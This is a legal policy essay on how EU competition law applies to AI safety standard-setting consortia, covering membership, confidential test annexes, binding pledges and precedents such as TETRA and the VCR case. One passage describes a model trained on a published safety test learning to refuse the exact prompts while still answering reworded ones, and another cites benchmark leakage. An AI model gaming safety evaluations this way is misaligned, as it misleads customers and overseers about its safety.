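The safety criterion is easier to defend. A company must publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks, show that its internal reviews can delay or suspend a release, and support safety research, including third-party evaluations. An outsider can check most of this, and a safety body has an obvious reason to ask for it. But the company must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, whereas IACS's ten criteria require no declaration of belief. This requirement would exclude a developer for thinking the risks exaggerated,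 even though that developer might have the most to say about whether a proposed threshold was too strict.

Willingness to contribute means taking part in the Forum's activities and supporting it financially for at least three years. IACS and X/Open also expected contributions, so the requirement is not unusual. The membership page does not state the amount, which could matter a great deal to a start-up.

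Procedure is the weakest point, because the page describes no voting rules, duty to give reasons or right of appeal. The Forum writes that it will "seek to admit" suitable companies, which leaves room for the discretion that the Commission criticised in X/Open. The Forum could easily add written reasons and an independent appeal without lowering its standards.

### When a closed group may still be lawful

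A group that does not meet the conditions in paragraph 452 can still try to fit one of the three examples in paragraph 470. The Commission also treats limited participation, such as an observer's seat, as a restriction, so a consortium that admits smaller rivals without a vote needs a justification.

*Several standards compete.* Several bodies work on AI safety practices, but their number matters less than whether a developer can choose between them. If large customers accept only the Forum's threshold, other bodies' documents do not help a company that had no say in setting it. A second body would also be a weak alternative if the same developers ran both. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a new body, and all three are founders of the Forum.

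The Forum could argue that no standard would be possible, or likely, without restricting who takes part. This is plausible when drafting the standard means discussing serious weaknesses in developers' safeguards, because developers might refuse to do that in front of companies that could not keep the information secret. It is much less plausible for a common scale of incident severity, which drafters could write without disclosing anything dangerous. The Forum has also grown from four members to six, so it would need to explain why a seventh would make agreement impossible. It would have to justify the restriction for each standard, with evidence such as a failed attempt in a wider group.

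*The restriction is temporary, with openings at major milestones.* The Forum has chosen its members since 2023, so it could not call its membership policy temporary. It could, however, set a time limit on the restriction for a particular project. For example, its members might spend three months on a first draft of a cyber threshold, then publish it and let every competitor join the group that revises it. The Forum would have to let competitors in while the threshold could still change. This is the most promising exception for frontier developers because they can satisfy it by planning the work properly, without having to prove what would have happened in a larger group.

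### Is a small expert group worth it?

One practical reason to keep the group small is speed. Developers release new models several times a year, so a standard that takes three years to write may describe systems that nobody sells any more. Large groups also contain companies with reasons to delay, such as a developer that expects to fail the test being written.

Competence also matters, because the people best able to say where a model's help with biology becomes dangerous include those who have tested the strongest models, and few companies have such models. If a majority with no experience of the problem could outvote them, the standard might be too weak to prevent the harm. Some discussions are also risky in themselves, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard is useful to an attacker.

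Excluded companies can reasonably object that they learn of the requirements too late to change them. Suppose six large developers require 200 hours of expert testing before every release. That is a small expense for a company with thousands of staff and two big releases a year, but it could ruin a start-up that updates its model every month. If a start-up had helped write the standard, it might have proposed full testing only when a model's abilities had changed substantially, which could give much the same protection at a fraction of the cost. The six developers may have intended no harm and simply written requirements that suit companies like themselves.

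The arguments for a small group justify limits on who does particular tasks better than they justify a closed membership. Speed is a reason to have a few people write the drafts, but not to stop others from proposing amendments. Security is a reason to require secure handling of sensitive documents, which a small company may be able to provide. If members need to be competent, the group can test for competence, but the size of a company's models is a poor measure of it. Consulting outsiders reduces the harm from a closed group, though a company that is only consulted has less influence than one that takes part.

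### A safety standard that a rival cannot meet

Allowing competitors to take part does not guarantee a fair standard. In the first example in the Guidelines' chapter on standardisation, a body sets safety standards that are widely used in its industry, and most competitors take part in the drafting. Before the body adopts a new standard, a newcomer develops a product that works differently but performs equally well, and the body's technical committee recognises this. Without any objective justification, the body then writes specifications that neither this product nor other new ones can meet.

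The European Commission concludes that participation is restricted and that the procedure does not seem transparent. The standard is likely to restrict competition because it will reduce innovation and variety. It is unlikely to qualify for the exception in Article 101(3). A neutral standard would probably have brought the same benefits.

The Commission reaches this result without evidence that the members intended to exclude anyone, and even though most competitors took part. The example is so clear because the body knew from the technical committee's finding that the newcomer's product was just as good, and could give no reason for keeping it out.

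Suppose a consortium writes a standard to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. Its members all use a separate filter that reads every request and answer and blocks dangerous ones. A newcomer instead removes dangerous material from the training data and monitors the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. The consortium's technical committee hires experts to attack both designs and finds that the two designs give equal protection. The final standard nevertheless requires every model to have a separate filter.

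The newcomer would then have to add a filter it did not need or lose customers who insist on compliance. The consortium would be in the same position as the body in the Commission's example.

Small changes to the facts could reverse the outcome. If the newcomer's design failed against a new kind of attack, the consortium would have an objective reason to reject it. It might also have one if outside auditors could inspect a filter but could not reliably inspect the monitoring of internal activity. The committee may be unable to tell whether the two designs are equivalent, because experts can only count successful attacks of the kinds someone has thought of. But a consortium that refused to test the newcomer's design could hardly rely on that uncertainty.

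The usual remedy is a technology-neutral standard, which specifies the result but not the method. The consortium could require a model to withstand specified attacks at a specified rate and let each developer decide how. Under paragraph 482, a standard should cover no more than is necessary for its aim, such as compatibility or a certain level of quality. The Commission adds that technology-neutral standards can bring larger benefits in certain circumstances.

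Under paragraph 482, drafters may depart from neutrality where a single technical solution is best for consumers or the wider economy, as is sometimes the case, but they should set that solution on a non-discriminatory basis. Content provenance is a good candidate for a single solution because it depends on a common format. The case for prescribing one design is weaker for safeguards inside a model, which rarely need to be compatible with a rival's.

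A neutrally worded test can also be biased. If the members choose attacks that their own filters are good at stopping, a different design may fail the test while protecting the public just as well. The newcomer therefore needs a say in how the consortium measures protection before the members settle on the test.

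## How open must the drafting be when some of the content is dangerous?

Under paragraph 453 of the Horizontal Guidelines, a standards developer should also have procedures that let stakeholders "effectively inform themselves" of upcoming, current and finished work in good time at each stage. Most groups can do this by publishing everything online. A group drafting an AI safety standard may be unable to, because a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has to specify what that help would look like.

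The European Commission does not define "stakeholders", but the word is broader than "competitors" in paragraph 452. For an AI safety standard, stakeholders would plausibly include business customers, companies that test models and independent researchers. They do not all need a vote, but they should be able to find out what the group is doing without knowing someone on the committee.

The Commission does not say how many days count as "in good time". A sensible test is whether a developer hears of a planned standard early enough to join the drafting, and sees the draft while its main choices can still change.

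### Does transparency mean publishing everything?

Paragraph 453 covers the drafting work and does not expressly require a group to publish every document. A consortium can announce that it is writing an annex of virology tests, explain why, and tell people how to apply to see it, without releasing any of the questions.

The argument for a stricter reading rests on the word "effectively". A developer that knows only that secret tests exist cannot tell whether its model will pass them. The Commission does not mention hazardous content in its chapter on standards, so the point is open. A group is probably allowed to keep an annex secret if developers can learn from the public part of the standard what their models have to achieve. The access condition governs whether they can obtain the finished tests.

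It is harder for drafters to justify withholding their reasons than withholding test questions. In the Commission's example of the excluded newcomer, the procedure "does not seem transparent". The facts mention no confidential documents, but the drafters had no objective reason for their specification. An AI consortium should therefore be able to explain publicly why it chose a threshold or a type of test, even if it cannot publish the test itself.

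Openness can also help a group that limits its membership. Under paragraph 471, keeping stakeholders informed and consulting them on work in progress may remove or lessen the harm from restricted participation. The Commission suggests collective representation as one way to do this, so an association of small AI developers might send one delegate for all its members. It cites the *Ship Classification* case, in which, according to Agence Europe, non-members gained full access to technical resolutions and the related background documents. In its commitments, IACS describes these documents as notes on the background and results of discussions in its technical groups. Outsiders who read such notes can challenge the reasoning behind a rule as well as its wording.

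A closed club can rely on paragraph 471, like paragraph 470, only in the individual assessment. The Commission also links the benefit of consultation to how far stakeholders can influence the result. Secrecy therefore harms a closed club's case more than an open one's, because everything the closed club withholds weakens the consultation on which its defence depends.

### Two reasons for secrecy

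Some material could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers:

- The public can see the research question, the general method, the main findings and a sample question with any hazardous details removed.
- Only trusted networks see detailed methods and full threat models, which describe how someone could use a model to cause harm.
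- Specific weaknesses in a model stay with those who need to act on them, such as its developer or a government agency. They may share them more widely once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set time such as 12 months.

The tiers are for test results, but they would also be a reasonable starting point for sorting the contents of a standard if two problems were fixed. First, the trusted networks can include other AI developers, and the Forum offers itself as an example without giving criteria for whom to trust. If its members wrote a standard and shared the second tier only among themselves, they would know important details before their rivals did. Second, the Forum gives "proprietary concerns" as one reason to withhold training data. A standards developer should keep commercial secrecy separate from safety, because a member's wish to protect its dataset is a poor reason to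 make rivals pass a test they cannot examine.

The other reason for secrecy applies even to harmless test questions, because published questions can end up in the data used to train models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four publicly available base models (models before their final training). One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, could write out 96% of the problems in a well-known coding test together with the reference solutions. When the leaked questions were counted as wrong, its average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), such contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, and test designers should hold some questions back.

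These tests measured ability, but the consequences could be worse for a test of safeguards. A model trained on the exact requests in a published test could learn to refuse them and still answer the same requests when they are reworded. It would pass the test, and customers would believe it was safe.

MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes a compromise between openness and secrecy. The consortium, which builds AI benchmarks, generated more than twice as many prompts as it needed and split them into a public practice test and a hidden official test. Developers can see what kind of question to expect but cannot train on the official questions. The hidden questions still need regular replacement because they can leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit in which, in 23% of its attempts, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 stated rules found only in a benchmark's hidden tests.

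A hidden test can also be unfair if the consortium's members write the questions, because only they know what is coming. The members should therefore not see the live questions either. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe a way to do this in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google and partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran confidential tests on a Gemini model inside a secure computing environment. Google could not see the questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The pilot covered one model, and a wider scheme would have to work for developers that do not use Google's cloud.

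### The TETRA radio standard

In the 1990s the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed TETRA, a radio standard that police forces, emergency services and railways now use in more than 120 countries. ETSI published the standard but kept secret the encryption algorithms that protect the radio signal.

ETSI's *Rules for the management of the TETRA standard encryption algorithms* (2023) set out who could see one of these algorithms. An applicant had to be a genuine designer or manufacturer of TETRA equipment, components or test simulators, or give exceptional reasons. It also had to sign a confidentiality undertaking. A custodian, normally ETSI's own secretariat, checked applications, kept a register of recipients and charged a fee to cover distribution costs.

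Researchers at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue got hold of the algorithms without ETSI's permission, from a radio they had bought online. They reported weaknesses to ETSI in early 2022, and ETSI released revised standards that October. The findings became public on 24 July 2023, according to Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*. ETSI later gave the date as August, but its own statement responding to the findings is dated 24 July (ETSI, 2023).

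ETSI at first meant to keep the replacement algorithms secret too. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible committee, told Zero Day that governments had strongly recommended secrecy (*Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*). Security experts, customers and some ETSI members objected (Zero Day, *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms*). In October 2023 the committee agreed by consensus to publish all the algorithms, old and new, and ETSI (2023) announced the decision on 14 November. ETSI published *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specifications* in July 2024.

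Much of TETRA's history counts against secrecy. Midnight Blue points out that TETRA had gone more than 20 years without in-depth public security research. Customers also suffered, because one algorithm gave less protection than its advertised strength suggested. ETSI had accepted a weaker design to satisfy export rules, which equipment makers knew but many buyers did not. Secrecy also failed to keep determined outsiders from seeing the algorithms.

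However, Murgatroyd noted that, apart from the weakened algorithm, the faults were in the part of the standard that ETSI had published. Even so, nobody had reported them for decades. ETSI also knew of no attacks on working networks, although, as the interviewer replied, an intelligence agency would not announce one.

A good encryption algorithm stays secure when everyone knows it, because its strength is in the key, as ETSI's *TCCE Activity Report 2023* acknowledges. But a list of dangerous virology questions has no key, and nobody can make it safe again after publication. For AI standards, TETRA is therefore a better argument for letting qualified outsiders inspect the secret material than for publishing all of it.

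ETSI's admission criteria would be too narrow for that purpose, because they admitted companies that made or tested equipment but required independent researchers to give exceptional reasons. Zero Day's interviewer suggested letting researchers examine secret algorithms in confidence and publish their findings once ETSI had fixed the problems, and Murgatroyd saw nothing wrong with the idea. An AI consortium could adopt this arrangement from the start.

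### A drafting procedure that serves both aims

Suppose a consortium of frontier developers wants a standard for testing whether a model gives dangerous help with viruses. It could draft the standard in four steps:

1. *Public work programme.* Before drafting starts, the consortium publishes the subject, the timetable and instructions for joining. It also announces that it plans a restricted annex and describes the kind of material that will go in it.
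2. *Public draft requirements.* The draft explains which abilities the test covers, how to score it and what result counts as a pass, with a harmless sample question. A developer should be able to plan its safeguards from this document.
3. *Comment period with written replies.* Anyone may comment for, say, six weeks. The drafters answer each substantial point in writing, with reasons, before they settle the text. Commenters send dangerous details to a custodian in confidence, and the drafters publish a safe summary.
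4. *Restricted annex.* This contains only material that would be dangerous in public, such as full threat models. Any organisation that meets published criteria for security and need can read it at the same time and on the same terms as members. A custodian who works for none of the developers decides on applications, gives reasons for refusals and tells applicants how to appeal.

The live test questions would stay outside the annex, with an independent evaluator who shows them to no developer.

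A consortium could hide a requirement that suits its members by deciding that it belongs in the restricted annex. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in the reporting of chemical and biological test results. It recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. A reviewer of a restricted annex could likewise confirm publicly that it adds no hidden requirements and does not favour one technical design. The reviewer should also recheck the annex periodically, because some material will stop being dangerous when developers fix the weakness it describes.

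This procedure would very probably satisfy paragraph 453, but six weeks is a long time in this industry, and writing replies takes staff away from other work. "Equal terms" may also be hard to achieve across borders. ETSI's custodian had to obtain any export licences that its country's customs services required, and similar controls on biological or cyber material could keep some foreign developers from reading an annex. A consortium could reduce that problem by putting as little as possible in the annex.

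### What drafters should not tell each other

Drafting meetings can also be too open if rivals use them to discuss their business plans. An engineer may innocently say that a new test would be impossible before the company's next release in March. An authority can then presume that every competitor in the room takes the date into account.

Information about a future model may be as sensitive as its launch date. In paragraph 414 the Commission lists exchanges that it or the courts have treated as restrictions by object, including exchanges about future product characteristics that matter to consumers, for which it cites its 2021 *Car Emissions* decision. It also gives the example of companies that meet to lobby on environmental rules, start discussing products under development, and reach an understanding not to sell anything cleaner than the law requires. AI developers would run the same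 risk if they met to write a minimum safety test and reached an understanding that none of them would exceed it.

Drafters often need facts about real models, but those facts can be old. The Commission treats information as historical when, for example, it is several times older than the industry's usual pricing cycle or contract length. Test results from a model withdrawn two years ago are unlikely to reveal much about its developer's current strategy.

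For more recent information, paragraph 407 suggests using a trustee (an independent third party) or a "clean team" of employees who are not involved in commercial operations and work under strict confidentiality. Each developer could tell a trustee how long it needs to introduce a test, and the trustee could propose one date for everyone. The trustee should be careful about sharing averages, because developers in a group of six may be able to work out each other's figures from them. A small developer may find it difficult to form a clean team if its safety researchers also help decide when a model is ready for release.

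The precautions for the meetings are simpler. Participants should check the agenda beforehand and keep to it, and they may bring a competition lawyer. Prompt, accurate minutes help them notice a slip and object to it.

It is dangerous to stay silent if someone reveals release plans. Under paragraph 410, a participant who wants no part in the discussion can say so at once and ask to change the subject. If the others carry on, that person should leave, make the reason obvious, and make sure the minutes record it.

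The consortium should publish its technical reasons and keep its members' product plans out of both the meetings and the minutes. Holding the meetings in public would not solve the problem of members disclosing these plans to competitors. If a member mentioned a release planned for March, absent competitors would learn of it from the livestream too.

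## When does a voluntary safety standard become compulsory?

The third condition in paragraph 451 is that members are not obliged to comply with the standard. This suits compatibility standards, because a company that sells a phone with an unusual charging socket inconveniences only its own customers. But if five AI developers block requests for help with biological weapons and a sixth does not, an attacker will use the sixth model. The developers most worried about such an attack therefore have the most reason to want a binding rule.

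Developers also have a commercial reason to want a standard to bind their rivals. A developer that delays a release for extra tests may lose customers to a rival that skips them, so each may accept the rule only if the others are bound too.

### A duty to sell nothing else

The European Commission considers the risk to competition "significantly increased" if members may make only conforming products (paragraph 464). In certain circumstances the agreement could even restrict competition by object. The Commission gives the example of electronics manufacturers with substantial market shares that develop a successor to the DVD. Their agreement probably restricts competition if they commit to making only products that conform, but is unlikely to do so if the work is open and transparent and they can still make other new products.

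The scope of the standard also matters, because the Commission is less concerned about standards for minor product characteristics. Developers required to use the same five labels for incident severity could still compete on almost everything, but they could not if they had to follow a complete code for training, testing and releasing models.

The exception in Article 101(3) covers only restrictions that are indispensable to an agreement's benefits. In paragraph 483, the Commission says that making a standard binding on the whole industry is "in principle" not indispensable. Developers could still try to justify a binding rule under the exception, but the Commission's position would make that harder.

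The Guidelines cite a case about video recorders for paragraph 464 and the rules on indispensability. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 December 1977* (1978) describes the case in full. At the time, only Philips and Sony had developed marketable video cassette systems for Europe. Together they had more than 70% of sales, and Philips was by far the larger of the two. Neither company's cassettes worked in the other's machines.

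From May 1975, Philips and six German manufacturers, including Grundig and Blaupunkt, agreed to follow the technical standards for Philips's system, called VCR. They wanted customers to be able to play a VCR cassette on as many makes of machine as possible. They licensed each other the necessary patents free of charge, and other makers of VCR machines could join.

However, the members had to follow the VCR standards whenever they made or sold any video cassette recorder, so they could not sell Sony's system, even alongside the Philips one. A company that left the agreement also lost its licences at once, while the remaining members could keep using its patents without paying.

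Philips replied that exclusivity was a fair return for free licences. It also argued that VCR could become established only if the licensees could not switch to another system. The Commission rejected the exclusivity and the exit terms. It found that the clauses had the object of restricting competition and that they might have excluded better systems. A milder duty, to follow the VCR standards when making VCR equipment, would have made the cassettes just as compatible. Philips's separate licences with other companies required only that. The members had cancelled the agreement by the time of the decision, but the Commission still declared it an infringement, without imposing a fine.

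AI developers can use the same distinction between duties attached to a product and duties attached to a company. A consortium could require every model that carries its safety mark to pass its tests, as long as members may also sell models without the mark. Prohibiting the unmarked models would repeat Philips's mistake.

The drafters of a safety standard could object that the milder duty worked for Philips because a Sony recorder did not harm people who owned VCR cassettes, whereas an unmarked AI model might help someone start an epidemic. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but the drafters can rely on it only in the individual assessment, because paragraph 451 makes no exception for safety.

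### Degrees of pressure

Between a standard that members may ignore and one they must obey, there are several ways to encourage compliance.

| Form of pressure | Likely position under Article 101 |
|---|---|
| Publishing the standard | Meets the third condition |
| A company's own public pledge | Meets it if the company can withdraw the pledge without its rivals' consent |
| A conformity mark | Meets it if members may also sell models without the mark |
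| Audit by other members | Usually meets it, but may reveal sensitive information |
| Expulsion for non-compliance | Depends on what the expelled member loses |
| A duty on members to comply | Fails it, and could restrict competition by object |
| Joint pressure on outsiders or their suppliers | Restricts competition by object |

A developer that publicly promises, on its own initiative, to follow a standard may get into trouble with its customers or a consumer authority if it breaks that promise. But if developers promise each other that each will comply as long as the rest do, their promises amount to an agreement to comply, even if no court could enforce it.

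Conformity marks help customers recognise products that meet a standard, as the European Commission accepts in paragraph 477. But an agreement that gives one body the exclusive right to test may reduce competition between testing companies. Under paragraph 484, the members can justify exclusivity for a limited period, for example to let the body recover large start-up costs. They also need safeguards, such as a test fee proportionate to the cost of testing.

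A certification mark can also put pressure on subcontractors to become certified. In a Dutch crane case cited by the Commission, certified firms could not subcontract to uncertified ones. The Commission reasoned that such a ban might not restrict competition if the certification system was completely open, independent and transparent and accepted equivalent guarantees from other systems. An AI consortium that wants its members to hire only certified testing companies should therefore accept certificates from other systems if they show the same competence.

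Audits by other members put pressure on a developer because it will not want to fail in front of rivals. They create no duty to comply if the developer is free to disregard the findings. The main danger is that auditors who work for competitors may see an unreleased model. Independent auditors would remove most of that danger, and they could publish whether a model passed without revealing when its developer plans to sell it.

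Expulsion is harder to classify. A consortium that withdraws its mark from a model that fails the tests is only keeping the mark accurate. But expulsion may also deprive a member of other things it depends on. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, for instance, share information about vulnerabilities and threats. If the Forum expelled a company for not applying a biosafety threshold, and the company stopped receiving those warnings, the threat of expulsion could work much like the exit terms in the VCR agreement. Losing the warnings could also make the company's models less safe. The Forum would do better to share warnings with companies whether or not they comply with a standard.

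### Pressure on outsiders and their suppliers

Unlike a consortium's members, outsiders have not agreed to its rules. If the members persuade dealers or suppliers to shun these outsiders, customers can no longer decide for themselves whether the standard is worth having. Paragraph 446 therefore treats such joint pressure as a restriction by object when it is part of a plan to exclude competitors.

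In the 1990s, the *Pre-insulated pipes* cartel of district heating pipe makers divided up markets and rigged bids in several European countries. It also used technical standards to delay a cheaper technology. In March 1995 a Swedish outsider, Powerpipe, won a large contract near Leipzig with a bid of about 26 million marks, against 32 million from the cartel's chosen winners. Three days later its rivals met in Düsseldorf and planned a boycott in which no producer would supply the project, none of their subcontractors would work for Powerpipe, and they would try to cut off its supply of plastic. The case is an extreme one for standards bodies because the boycott did not depend on a technical standard.

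A Belgian case about washing machines is closer to AI because the standard had a real safety purpose. A badly designed washing machine can let dirty water flow back into the public supply. In December 1978, manufacturers and sole importers agreed with ANSEAU, the association of Belgium's water companies, on a label for machines that met the safety requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 December 1981* (1982) records how the label became compulsory in practice:

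- Only manufacturers and sole importers could get labels, for a few francs each. A parallel importer, who buys genuine machines in another country and resells them, had to have every machine examined separately for about 10,000 francs.
- Advertisements warned that a machine without the label might mean heavy inspection costs and even temporary disconnection from the water supply.
- ANSEAU wrote to dealers that their unlabelled machines did not meet the requirements. About half of the machines named in one such letter were on ANSEAU's own list of machines that did.
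- Water companies inspected homes. The owner of an unlabelled machine that was not on the list had three months to supply a plan of its water circuit, and had to take part of the machine to pieces for the check.

One of the trade bodies had called the scheme a "weapon" against parallel imports. The Commission fined ANSEAU and the companies that had helped draft the agreement. It considered ANSEAU the most responsible, because the water companies' public role had made it possible to present the agreement as obligatory. In *IAZ*, the Court of Justice agreed with the Commission that the scheme aimed to restrict competition, although it also aimed to protect public health.

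A good safety purpose does not excuse a scheme that denies outsiders a fair way to prove their products are safe. An AI consortium can explain what its mark certifies and recommend it to customers. It should not tell them that an unmarked model is unsafe if it knows only that nobody has tested the model under its scheme.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and they also rent computing power to other AI developers. If the Forum's members agreed that these three would refuse to serve any developer that ignored a Forum standard, this would be one of the strongest forms of joint pressure on outsiders, because a small developer without access to large data centres could not train or run its models.

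### When customers insist

A voluntary standard can become unavoidable without anyone organising a boycott. For example, a bank may decide to buy only models with a certain safety mark, and other banks may decide the same. The European Commission calls a standard "de facto" if it is not legally binding but most of the industry uses it in practice.

Such a standard can still meet the third condition, because paragraph 451 refers to agreements that contain no obligation to comply, and here the pressure comes from customers' individual choices. Penalising drafters because customers like their standard would also be perverse. But a developer that departs from the standard would find few buyers, so its freedom to do so would be worth little.

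The Commission's chapter on standard terms covers the model contracts that companies in an industry share. Online shoppers find it difficult to judge whether a payment system is safe or a returns policy is fair, so they tend to prefer widespread practices. Terms on such matters can become a de facto standard with effects "very close to a compulsory standard", and the Commission analyses them accordingly (paragraph 503). The same reasoning suits AI, although the passage is not about technical standards. Few customers can test whether a model would resist a determined attacker, so they may rely on the most common safety mark.

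Wide use alone does not make an agreement unlawful. In another of the Commission's examples, about 80% of a country's electricity contracts with end-users follow a trade association's model terms. The Commission sees no likely restriction because any supplier can use the terms, none has to, and they do not deal with prices. Access would also be the main concern for AI developers, who would need a fair chance to earn a mark if most customers demanded it. Under paragraph 486, shutting others out of a de facto standard may eliminate competition, which would also rule out the exception in Article 101(3).

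Insurers, like customers, could press developers to adopt a standard. If one insurer refuses to cover losses caused by unmarked models, developers can look for another, but insurers that adopt the same exclusion together have made their own agreement. The Commission worries about standard insurance terms that limit customers' choice of the risks covered, and suggests letting each insurer add further risks. An insurers' association could therefore publish a model policy that refers to an AI safety standard, provided any insurer could still cover a developer that has other evidence of safety.

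Similarly, a cloud provider that sets its own safety conditions for customers has not made an agreement with its rivals. Its contracts with those customers are still agreements, and a dominant provider would also have to comply with Article 102, which prohibits abuse of a dominant position. The Commission would look more closely if several providers introduced the same condition shortly after a meeting of the consortium that wrote the standard.

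The consortium can reduce the pressure by giving its mark to any design that an independent evaluator finds equally safe. Customers could then insist on the mark without forcing every developer to use the same design.

### Certifiers and the law

EU law can also apply to a private certifier that has made no agreement with any company's competitors. The leading case is *Fra.bo*, which the Court of Justice decided on 12 July 2012 under the rules on free movement of goods between member states (now Article 34 of the Treaty), not under Article 101.

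Fra.bo made copper fittings for water pipes and wanted to sell them in Germany, where DVGW, a private association, wrote standards for such products and certified them. In June 2005 DVGW cancelled Fra.bo's certificate because the company had not submitted a positive report on a 3,000-hour test, according to *Can Article 28 EC (now Article 34 TFEU) be applied* (2012). DVGW argued that, as a private body, it was free to set stricter standards than those in other member states, and that only Germany could be responsible for a breach of free movement.

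The Court disagreed for three reasons, set out in European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012). German law treated products with a DVGW certificate as compliant. DVGW was in practice the only body that could certify these fittings, because the alternative, a report from an independent expert, was too costly and cumbersome to be of much use. Almost all German consumers bought certified fittings. The Court concluded that DVGW "in reality holds the power to regulate the entry into the German market".

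Developers usually sell access to AI models as a service, so Article 34 would rarely apply directly. But the Court had already applied other Treaty freedoms to private bodies before *Fra.bo*, so a European developer could try a similar argument against an AI certifier that controlled access to a national market. The argument would be much stronger if national law treated certified models as safe. Without such a law, a popular certification mark would have only some of the features that decided *Fra.bo*.

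The judgment leaves the boundary unclear. European Law Blog asks whether the result would have been the same if some consumers had ignored the certificates, or if the expert's report had been easier to get. The Court also did not explain how a private certifier can justify its restrictions. The blog infers that a certifier probably needs a valid reason to reject equivalent certificates from other member states. An AI certifier should therefore be ready to explain why it rejects another laboratory's test results.

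The state has more freedom than competitors to make a standard compulsory, because Article 101 does not apply to conduct that national law requires. Lexgo, a Belgian legal news site, describes a case about an Italian law that imposed minimum tariffs on private certification companies. The Court of Justice found no evidence that the law encouraged anti-competitive practices and held that EU competition rules did not prohibit it. Such a law could still violate the rules on free movement.

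Companies remain responsible for whatever they add to a legal requirement. Belgian decrees required washing machines to meet safety rules before anyone connected them to the water supply, but did not require anyone to reserve the labels for sole importers. If a law required AI developers to meet a consortium's standard, the duty to comply would come from the state, but the consortium would still be answerable for how it drafted the standard and whom it allowed to certify models. Those choices would matter more because outsiders could no longer ignore the standard. A law that bound developers in advance to every future version would be risky, since a few companies could then change their rivals' legal duties by amending their own standard.

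Asking for legislation is therefore the safer course for developers who want a standard to bind everyone. They can write a voluntary standard together and jointly ask a government to make it compulsory. The Commission's competition department accepted this kind of joint preparation in a case about car manufacturers, as long as the companies used it only to influence legislation and not to coordinate their conduct on the market.

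### Minimum standards and agreements to do no more

The same case, *Car Emissions*, is the main authority on agreements that hold down safety or environmental performance. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm health. Selective catalytic reduction removes much of them by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. More thorough cleaning uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

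According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills from June 2009 to October 2014. They also exchanged figures on average consumption. The Commission said, in a statement quoted by DieselNet, that this removed uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust beyond the legal requirements. The decision was the first EU cartel prohibition based solely on a restriction of technical development. The law firm Kramer Levin reports that the Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen companies €875 million in total but did not fine Daimler because it had disclosed the cartel.

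The carmakers agreed on product features that reduced competition to do better than emissions law required, though they did not agree to break that law. Customers who would have paid for a cleaner car, or one that needed fewer refills, had less to choose from.

The letter also lists cooperation that the department saw no reason to pursue. The companies had jointly written minimum quality requirements for parts of the cleaning system, which each could exceed. They had standardised the neck of the AdBlue tank so that any pump or bottle would fit. They had concentrated their joint development on one type of system but remained free to develop others. The letter gives the department's views and is not a formal decision, but it is useful because it shows that the department accepted a common minimum while objecting to an understanding that discouraged the same companies from doing better with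 the same technology.

Suppose AI developers write a standard that calls for two weeks of adversarial testing by outside experts before each major release. As a voluntary minimum, this raises little concern. But if they also agree that nobody will test for more than two weeks, no developer has to worry that a rival will advertise a month of testing and make it look careless. A developer that would have tested for longer might have found a weakness that everyone else missed. The agreement removes competition on safety and would very probably restrict competition by object.

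Developers could reach such an understanding without putting it in the standard, by telling each other how much testing they planned. A rule against advertising extra tests would also be dangerous, because it would remove much of the commercial reward for doing them. A developer that independently decides to stop at two weeks does not breach Article 101. Drafters can help keep the position clear by writing "at least two weeks" and stating that members may do more.

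An upper limit on a model's abilities raises a different problem, because it restricts development itself, as a slowdown agreement does.

### The rule for sustainability standards

A binding minimum is still a duty to comply, so it fails the third condition even if members may exceed it. The Commission is more generous towards sustainability standards, which competitors write for goals such as cutting pollution or improving animal welfare. Under paragraph 549, these are unlikely to have appreciable negative effects on competition if they meet six conditions:

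1. The procedure is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part.
2. Companies that do not wish to participate have no direct or indirect obligation to comply.
3. The standard may bind participants, but they remain free to apply higher standards.
4. The parties exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard objectively requires.
5. Everyone has effective and non-discriminatory access to the result, including any label, and outsiders can adopt the standard later.
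6. Either the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participants' combined share does not exceed 20% of any affected market.

The third condition is the one that attracts AI developers, because it would allow them to promise each other to run certain tests and to appoint someone to check that they had. The European Commission observes in paragraph 553 that a monitoring system makes a sustainability standard more likely to achieve its aim.

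It is unsettled whether AI safety counts as sustainability. The Commission defines sustainable development broadly, as using today's resources without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their needs. Its list of objectives includes human rights and resilient infrastructure, and is expressly not exhaustive. A standard that prevents engineered epidemics or attacks on power grids could fit this definition at least as well as one that gives farm animals more space.

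The Commission's economic reasoning about sustainability standards also applies to AI safety. The Commission is concerned about harm to third parties that companies and their customers do not take into account, and about the company that pays to act first while its competitors benefit. Preventing misuse of an AI system protects many people who will never be the developer's customers, so the developer may spend less on it than society would want. Like sustainability standards, AI safety standards often set a goal and leave the method open, and they seldom require one company's product to work with another's.

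The best argument against this reading is that the Commission already deals with safety in its ordinary chapter on standards, where the first example is a safety standard. If preventing harm to third parties were enough to make a standard "sustainable", the more generous rule would cover a large share of industrial safety standards. The Commission would probably have stated such a large change explicitly. It also ties sustainability to the United Nations' development goals, which are not closely related to the misuse of AI models.

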